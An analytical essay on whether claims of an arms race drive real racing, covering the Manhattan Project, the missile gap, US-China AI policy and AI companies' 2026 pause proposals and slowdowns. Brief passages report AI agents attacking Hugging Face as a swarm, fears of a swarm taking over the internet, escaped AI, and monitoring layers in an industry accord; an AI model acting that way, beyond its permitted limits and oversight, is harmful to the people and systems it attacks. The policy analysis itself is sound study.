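### The race against a German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what governments would do with it. He changed his mind because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy nucleus, and he thought Hitler might get a bomb before anyone else. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942.

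Two months earlier, Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, had met the country's nuclear physicists. Their leader, Werner Heisenberg, was sceptical, and Germany gave up the idea of a bomb, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Belfield adds that Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that Germany needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons.

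Even this account may make Germany sound too much like a competitor. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that a German bomb programme "was never started", so Germany had no crash programme to drop in 1942. German physicists were studying nuclear energy on a budget of about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Popp and colleagues dispute the historian Mark Walker's view that the German scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, but both sides agree that the Nazi state never attempted the industrial effort that a bomb required.

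The Americans' belief that they were in a race did not cause Germany to race. They kept their project secret, and German intelligence apparently had no idea how large it was, so Germany neither heard the claim nor reacted to it. The case is therefore weak evidence that race claims cause rivals to race. It does show that able and well-meaning people can race for years with no one racing against them.

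The Manhattan Project scientists had good reasons to start. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later said that he had to assume a full German effort unless he had positive knowledge to the contrary. Any other assumption, he said, would have been "unsound and dangerous" (quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Popp and colleagues think that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun an all-out project by about mid-1940. One reader accused Belfield of hindsight, since the scientists had to weigh the possibility that a murderous regime would have the only atomic bombs. Belfield agreed that they were arguably right, given what they knew. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), a shorter version of his argument, calls them "surely right" to lead the effort in 1942, but adds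 that better intelligence could have reduced the need for it.

The scientists' conduct after better intelligence arrived is harder to defend. By 1944 it was clear that Germany had not got beyond preliminary research. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project late that year, the only scientist to do so for moral reasons, according to the introduction to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. The scientists did badly on Biggs's test for a justification, because nearly all of them carried on after they no longer had grounds to believe Germany was close to a bomb. The war with Japan did give them another reason to continue.

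The Manhattan Project helped start a race with the Soviet Union. Soviet spies copied its secrets, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Belfield thinks it plausible that the scientists' fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Without that fear, the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control would have had a better chance.

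That is speculative, because Soviet physicists knew about fission too. In 1942 one of them, Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on the subject, which he took as a sign of secret weapons work. The Soviet leadership learned of the American effort from this gap in publication, from stolen documents and finally from Hiroshima, and speeches about a race played no part. The case is partial evidence that racing on a false belief about one rival can start a real race with another. The other explanation is that any great power would have wanted the bomb once physicists knew it was possible.

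### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report, a secret review for President Eisenhower, warned of a growing Soviet lead in missiles. If the warning was right, a surprise attack could soon destroy most American bombers on the ground. The forecasts in the table below and the missile count for the end of 1960 come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The later figures come from declassified intelligence estimates, including the one in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

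| Source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast for 1960, made in late 1957 | 500 |
| CIA forecast for 1960, made in late 1957 | 100 |
| CIA forecast for the end of 1960, made early that year | 36 |
| Missiles deployed at the end of 1960 | 2 |
| US intelligence estimate of September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent from that estimate, for mid-1961 | About 50 |
| US intelligence estimate for mid-1964 | 205–235 |

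Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, later recalled a 1961 estimate of "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs, which Belfield dates to June. The September document gives a higher figure, and the June estimate was much higher still. But Ellsberg's number was close to the truth, according to a later estimate that the U.S. State Department also published, which found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM model on only four launchers at one site.

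Until 1960, analysts told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and politicians repeated the number as if it were the Soviet plan. This confusion, which also affects claims about AI, caused much of the error. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest figures, and John F. Kennedy chose to believe them during his 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, deliberately encouraged the false belief, hoping to look strong without paying for the missiles. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" and told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

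The United States raced because of that belief and continued after learning it was wrong. Ellsberg put the American force at about 40 operational ICBMs in 1961. By the middle of the decade, the country planned to have 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 of the larger Titan II, according to a press article in the CIA's files.

#### Whether the gap came true

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Someone who had warned of a missile gap in 1957 could then have claimed to have been right all along, as in Merton's "reign of error". But the order of events is evidence against the simple explanation that American alarm produced the Soviet missiles. US analysts concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and press ahead with a better one. The analysts also believed that Moscow wanted several hundred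 launchers as soon as practicable. If they were right, the Soviet Union had planned the growth in its missile force up to 1964 before most of the American build-up.

The later growth of the Soviet missile force looks more like a reaction to the American one. In March 1963 American analysts still saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match the United States in numbers, although they thought it would not accept inferiority, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). For the rest of the decade they underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as they had overestimated it in the 1950s. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* explains that the estimates missed how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force.

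Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who oversaw the American nuclear build-up, came to see the Soviet build-up as partly a reaction to it. In a 1967 speech on missile defence, recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he described this nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" and said that the United States would have built fewer missiles if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

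But McNamara was describing a Soviet reaction to American missiles, not to talk of a gap. Soviet leaders certainly heard that talk, but since they knew their own numbers, they learned from it mainly that Khrushchev's bluff was working. They also had other reasons to build. In 1962 they had to withdraw their missiles from Cuba, and in 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues overthrew him and tried to end his policy of restraint on military spending. The missile gap is therefore partial evidence that racing on a false belief can help make the belief true, but weak evidence that the talk itself caused the Soviet buildup. Inside the United States, the talk helped win support for the missiles.

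In a speech on October 21, 1961, the Pentagon official Roswell Gilpatric signaled to the Soviets that Washington knew the missile gap in their favor didn't exist. Belfield, drawing on Ellsberg, writes that Khrushchev felt humiliated and responded with nuclear tests, including the largest explosion ever. The speech didn't cause that explosion, because Khrushchev had announced the test four days earlier, but it may still have added to Soviet distrust of Kennedy, as Belfield suggests.

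Another reader objected that Belfield had chosen two cases of exaggerated fear and barely mentioned cases of the opposite mistake. For example, American analysts had expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. Belfield replied that he meant to tell a cautionary tale and had not tried to find out which mistake was more common. He also mentions that in the 1970s the Soviet Union wrongly assumed the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after the United States had already dismantled its own.

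### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game played in China for more than two thousand years. That October the Obama White House published two reports on AI, one of which showed that China had overtaken the United States in the number of deep learning papers. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later China's State Council published its AI plan.

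The New York Times reported that year, citing two professors who had advised the Chinese government, that AlphaGo's defeat of Lee had been a sort of "Sputnik moment" for China. China's AI plan also gave other countries' efforts as a reason to act, calling AI a new focus of international competition and describing how developed countries were making it a national strategy.

But the Chinese government had heard hardly any race claims. AlphaGo showed what a foreign company could do, and the White House reports were mostly about research funding, jobs and safety. Neither carried the message that America must hurry because China would not stop. China's interest in AI was also older than AlphaGo. The government listed AI among the priorities of its Internet Plus policy in July 2015 and issued a three-year plan for AI in May 2016, before the White House reports came out. The match against Ke Jie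 took place only eight weeks before China published its national strategy, too late to explain it. This is partial evidence that a foreign lead made China speed up and weak evidence that American rhetoric did.

The plan's effect on the United States is better documented. Transformer reports that American defence circles noticed it at once, and that the consultancy Booz Allen and a Washington think tank soon compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored article. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and the United States imposed broad chip controls in October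 2022.

Americans therefore heard a Chinese statement of ambition, cited it and changed what they did. This is only partial evidence that race claims produced racing. By 2021 China also had large AI companies and a modernising army, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown how fast the technology was moving. A commission looking only at those facts might have reached the same conclusions.

### How fear of one AI company led to the next

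The records are better for companies because lawsuits have made private messages public. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". OpenAI announced its existence that December.

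Altman's email is a race claim in the strict sense. He sent it privately to one person and proposed that the new project should support regulation, so he wasn't using the claim to fend off regulation. But he was pitching to Musk, who was rich and known to fear DeepMind. Musk's fear was evidently real. In February 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that DeepMind's chief executive might create an "AGI dictatorship", and that they were now worried Musk might do the same.

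The pattern continued after Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer. Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. When he introduced the company that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic.

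Each founder thought someone untrustworthy would otherwise build the technology first, and each added a competitor that the others then had to worry about. This pattern is strong evidence that belief in a race created new racers, because the founders recorded the belief at the time and acted on it, and Altman didn't yet have a company to promote. It is only partial evidence that the belief sped up the whole field. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and its commercial promise would have drawn in other companies regardless of anyone's fears. Personal ambition and quarrels between founders also mattered.

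#### The release of ChatGPT

A belief about rivals changed OpenAI's plans within weeks, leading to the launch of ChatGPT. In November 2022, OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 for release in 2023. According to The New York Times, its executives told staff to release a chatbot quickly using an older model, partly because some of them worried that a competitor would release one first. The Atlantic later reported that the executives had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

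Anthropic did have a chatbot, but the fear that the company was about to release it seems to have been mistaken. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude that spring, and later wrote that it had decided to use the model for safety research before putting it on sale. ChatGPT's success then set off Google's "code red", and Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, so within four months of ChatGPT's launch the rivals were behaving much as OpenAI's executives had feared.

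If a rumour counts as a race claim, the first three questions have clear answers here, and OpenAI's rivals were plainly responding to ChatGPT. There is strong evidence that fear of a rival led OpenAI to launch it sooner. The main alternative explanation is that OpenAI wanted user feedback before it released GPT-4, but that would have given it a reason to release a chatbot at some point, not to hurry. Google might well have released its own chatbot within a year or two anyway, so the rumour probably affected when the race began more than whether it began.

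### Chip controls and Chinese self-reliance

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the administration cut China off from the best AI chips and the machines used to make them.

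In March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing the "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. China then limited exports of chip metals, set up a larger state fund for chipmakers and adopted a more forceful Five-Year Plan. But Xi was complaining about American actions, and the American export controls would have hurt Chinese companies just as much if Sullivan had said nothing. China had also set up its first big chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. The case is partial evidence that American actions strengthened an existing Chinese policy, but weak evidence about the effect of race talk, except that such talk helped to justify the controls in Washington.

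An episode in 2025 comes closer to separating the effect of words from that of actions, because the United States eased a restriction while its rhetoric stayed competitive. When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China was not getting America's best, second-best or third-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August the Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting, and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

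If China had been responding only to American actions, it should have bought more chips when the controls were loosened. But the offer came with an explanation that made buying them look like a trap. This is unusually good evidence that a statement about the competition can change a rival's conduct. It is still partial, because Chinese regulators had also publicly questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and had long wanted companies to buy Huawei's products. They may have used the insult as an excuse to do what they already preferred.

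### The Action Plan in Shanghai

Samm Sacks reported from Shanghai that a Chinese participant blamed the Action Plan's first line for making things harder for advocates of guardrails. But nobody has identified a rule that China dropped or weakened because of it. The participant also spoke within days of the plan's publication, so the remark was closer to a forecast than a report of its effects. A Chinese advocate of safety might also have wanted to persuade an American visitor that Washington should change its tone.

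China's next actions give the forecast little support. Three days after the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by proposing an international organisation for cooperation on AI. In September Chinese authorities published a new version of their AI safety framework, with more on the loss of human control. Still, officials can promote cooperation abroad while giving companies more freedom at home, and the rules might have been stricter without the American plan. But for now the Shanghai account is weak evidence that American rhetoric changed Chinese policy.

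Abiri describes an earlier case in which race claims may have loosened regulation. China's 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required companies to get approval before releasing any such service. The final version, issued that July, dropped this blanket requirement and an unrealistic demand that all output be true. Abiri cites scholars who suggest that seeing AI as a security race shapes Chinese regulation. The easing was narrow, since companies still had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and follow the rules on political content. Complaints from Chinese companies and a weak economy could explain the easing equally well, so this evidence is weak too.

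### Experiments on race framing

An experiment could avoid most of these problems by giving one group a race claim and another group none, but good experiments on AI are scarce. The most useful one is part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. *Support for AI Development* (2024) confirms that the sample was representative. The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three short news articles or none. The first quoted a national security official who wanted the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking giving the same warning and appealing to common humanity.

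Participants then rated how much they agreed with two policies: investing more in military AI even if it made an arms race worse, and working with China even if the United States had to give up some advantages. The article about staying ahead of China made little difference. Musk's warning was the only message with a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. Many people saw no conflict between the policies, since 29% of those who favoured cooperation also wanted more military AI.

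The experiment can't show that race claims have no effect on public opinion, because all the participants, including those who got no article, first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". It therefore tested the effect of adding more race talk. It also measured support for military spending and cooperation, but not for regulation or faster civilian AI development. The result is weak evidence on whether race framing increases support for speed, but better evidence that a warning about the race can reduce support for an arms build-up.

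A poll by America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, found a larger effect. After a prompt about China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% of Americans wanted policies that would let the US develop AI as quickly as possible, 14 percentage points more than before it. But the poll had no control group. The same people answered both times, and some may have changed their answers because the prompt made it obvious what the pollsters were interested in.

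In an April 2026 poll, a majority of voters chose stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The poll gave every respondent this trade-off, so it can't show how many more would have chosen stricter rules if it hadn't mentioned China.

Unlike the surveys of what voters want, a laboratory game can measure whether people race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an imaginary AI race in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a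 maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The two main predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. When the two were level, the odds of an unsafe move were roughly 80% higher if the opponent had just made one. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was less certain, because its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis accounted for each player's first choice.

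These patterns support the last step of a self-fulfilling race, in which one side sees the other hurry and hurries too. They are weaker evidence for the first step, because all the players knew they were in a race and nobody made claims about their opponents. An experiment could test the effect of race talk directly by telling half the pairs beforehand that their opponent would never play safe, then comparing the two groups' first-round choices.

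## Comparing words with conduct when rivals offer to slow down

In 2026, the leading American AI companies heard their rivals say publicly that they were willing to slow down. This was nearly the reverse of the missing experiment, in which participants would be told that their opponents would never play safe. Race claims could be accurate reports, justifications or self-fulfilling beliefs, and each reading predicts something different about what happens next.

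If race claims are accurate reports, companies will slow down only under an agreement they can verify. A company that is really in a race can't rely on a rival's promise, so it will make small changes that barely set it back, ask for inspections and otherwise keep its speed. A long, expensive slowdown by one company alone would be evidence against this reading.

If a developer talks about a race to justify speed it wants for another reason, a rival's offer to slow down removes the stated reason but leaves the real one. The developer is then likely to give a new reason, perhaps that the danger was exaggerated or that the benefits can't wait. Developers can honestly have several reasons for moving fast, so a new one is more suspicious if they never mentioned it before the offer.

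If the belief that rivals would not stop is self-fulfilling, a credible signal from one side should change what the others do. To be credible, the signal must involve a real sacrifice, not just a promise. If rivals still carry on at full speed, the belief was probably correct all along.

### Promises tied to a rival's behaviour

Well before 2026, AI companies had made promises that depended on what their rivals did. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause. It can easily avoid doing so, because it decides which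 rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are. In September 2026 its leaders were linking the arrival of AGI to their own model, and the clause does not require OpenAI to assist anyone if it thinks it is ahead.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has contained a clause that lets the company lower its standards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, it "may adjust our requirements", but it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used this clause either. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of its coming model, Astra, as the framework required,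 because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training but kept a narrower one. TIME reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition makes sense because the leader has the least to lose by waiting. By September outsiders such as Karpf thought that Anthropic was winning. But the promise did not apply given Anthropic's conclusion in August that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

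In all three cases, the company that made the promise also decides whether the condition has been met, so a rival learns little from the promise about what the company will do.

### Offers and refusals from June to December 2026

On June 4 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition, followed in July. Its 1,171 signatories worked for AI companies and included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed.

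Nobody who signed promised to slow down. The accurate-report reading predicts this request, since people trapped in a race would ask for a way to verify an agreement before offering to keep one. The signatures may still have changed expectations. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something and also knows that the others know it. In an assurance game, companies that are all privately willing to slow down may race because they lack this common knowledge. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

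#### Pachocki's essay and Amodei's plan

Pachocki (2026) went further than the petition in *An Alien Mind*, the September 6 essay that warned against scaling at maximum speed. He said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies were covered by shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could then enforce.

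Pachocki also said that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself because he believed this was the only way to remain at the frontier. He did not think that greatly accelerating the research was the right choice for the field as a whole. He was describing something close to a textbook prisoner's dilemma from the inside. He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other people's AI. An agreement among the leading companies wouldn't remove that need, because one careless developer outside the agreement would be enough to create it. Pachocki warned against letting the need for defences become "an excuse for recklessness".

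By September 11 Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its promises and inspect its training methods as well as its finished models.
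2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators at once, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would make cheating easier to detect. Anthropic's limits on speed, however, depended on other companies and on governments.

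Amodei gave reasons for changing his mind that had nothing to do with his rivals' promises. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated swarm. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He thought calls for a slowdown in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

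Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean ending innovation, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. This quick agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Altman had already been considering a coordinated slowdown and Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if everyone joined it.

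#### The American refusal

The Trump administration rejected the idea within days. The president invoked the contest with China, as Bessent had the week before. He also called the companies' concerns "a hoax" during a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Garekar reported that the president said robots were not going to take over the world and that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

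If the danger is a hoax, there is no reason to slow down even if China does. Trump may have believed both that AI was safe and that China would not stop, but the first belief alone was reason enough to refuse. He also had an economic reason. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI, so a slowdown could have hurt millions of American investors whatever China did.

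The administration had already shown that it could hold back a leading American developer. In June it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity protections. It used export control law, since there was no AI safety law. The ban was far from a pause in development, but it shows that the administration would accept some delay when it saw a danger itself.

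#### China's reply and the incident hotline

When asked on September 14 about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, quotes analysts who saw the essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance in the name of safety.

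Amodei's terms help explain that reaction. He wanted China to accept similar limits on its pace while the United States kept its chip controls and did more to stop distillation. In the assurance game described earlier, a joint slowdown is worth 4 to each side, a race 2, and racing alone 3. Suppose a slowdown that keeps China permanently behind is worth only 2.5 to China. China would then do better by racing, even if it were certain the United States would slow down. It would still prefer the unequal slowdown to a race, so the terms would have put it in a prisoner's dilemma. Better verification alone would not change its choice. The United States would have to improve the terms until they were worth more than 3 to China, or penalize cheating.

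Amodei replies that the chip controls make American restraint feasible. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's position as saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The controls may make American companies more willing to slow down while making Chinese companies less willing.

After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a smaller agreement to hold a dialogue on AI risks and create a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Amodei called the mechanism a hotline and welcomed it in a footnote to his second essay. Its status was unclear by early December, and Bessent did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, at a summit in Shenzhen in November. Either country could use a hotline to warn the other that its own AI had escaped,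 but not to find out how fast the other was training new models.

#### The White House accord

On September 29, about two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole system. The accord allows for later laws but creates no new legal duties.

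The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first step. His second step was meant to limit the rate of progress, and none of the four layers does that. That omission is presumably why both Amodei and Huang, who had dismissed the risks as overblown, could sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

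#### The November essays and the Chinese advisers

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei proposed that legislation require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons included that authoritarian states must not build it first and that AI has benefits, which would count against stopping even if every rival stopped.

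A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable a superintelligence could become relative to people, but they also praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. They therefore had a reason to keep competing that did not depend on fear of a rival.

On December 2, at a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese experts rejected these calls to slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." But Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao would accept restrictions on systems that might exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei worries about similar systems. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy,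 wanted evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace. He also called for mandatory incident reporting and a shared American and Chinese definition of an AI accident.

Gao and Gong are advisers, and they were answering two American executives whose country's president had refused to slow down. Their answer is some evidence that China would not slow down first. It is much weaker evidence about what China would do if Washington offered a joint slowdown, because Washington has made no such offer.

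### What the companies slowed and what they released

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote essays and also slowed or delayed some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's account of its first two slowdowns, including a pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers a third slowdown, and Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) covers Anthropic's delay.

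| When | Company | What it slowed | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | A restricted form of code execution soon resumed |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run, put on hold | Smaller training runs; GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3 |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until October 1 | A personal assistant and other new products came out on September 29 |
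| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks, to January | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out in November |

OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Altman later wrote that slowing development had hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

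But the slowdowns were narrow. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it would slow the model down. Five days after the release, it revealed that an even stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Curi and colleagues reported. And in mid-August, around the time of the pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That figure counts experiments regardless of size, so it could rise while large training runs were paused. Even so, it suggests that the pause affected certain kinds of work while OpenAI's other research remained active.

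The delays also look small compared with the extra year or two that Amodei said was necessary before models became critically dangerous. Postponing one training run by six weeks may not even delay progress by six weeks, since Anthropic's researchers can improve their methods while they wait.

#### OpenAI pauses and Anthropic carries on

Events in August 2026 tested the warning in Anthropic's policy about one developer pausing while others continue. On August 14 Anthropic said that it did not need to pause, and on August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Anthropic, which continued, maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had led OpenAI to pause.

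Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, in which case its policy gave it no reason to join the pause. But OpenAI had sent a signal that required some sacrifice, and Anthropic, its closest rival, did not visibly respond for three months. OpenAI paused without waiting for Anthropic. A company that could not slow down alone would not have done that, unless the pause was short enough that it lost very little ground.

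#### Fourteen days instead of sixty

In November Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, though Amodei acknowledged that he had called for 60. The 46-day gap may be the best available measure of how much competition constrains Anthropic, because it separates what the company will do alone from what its chief executive thinks every company should do. Some of the gap could have other causes, such as doubts about whether a two-month wait is practical yet. If competition explains most of it, Anthropic should move towards 60 days as soon as a law or an agreement binds its rivals to the same wait. If Anthropic still argued for 14 days after such a law came, competition would have been an excuse for the shorter wait.

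### Whether the leaders were protecting their position

Critics in both Washington and Beijing said the front-runners were calling for a slowdown to keep their lead. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that the companies were trying to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Large companies can pay for audits and safety tests more easily than small ones can.

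The Global Times article also compares Anthropic's words with its spending. Amodei's September essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. Anthropic had recently agreed to buy $35 billion of computing power from one supplier and $45 billion from another, and to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Zhang suggested that a call for caution could make slower revenue growth look like responsible leadership.

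Sacks also wrote that a company whose AI causes a damaging cyberattack faces enormous lawsuits, so it has a selfish reason to slow down.

The spending is the strongest part of this case. Much of the computing power will serve customers, and Amodei never proposed to stop building AI, so the contracts don't contradict his essay. But Slantchev found that mobilisation makes fighting more attractive, and the contracts similarly make racing more rewarding if the talks fail. A rival would be sensible to give more weight to the contracts than to the essay.

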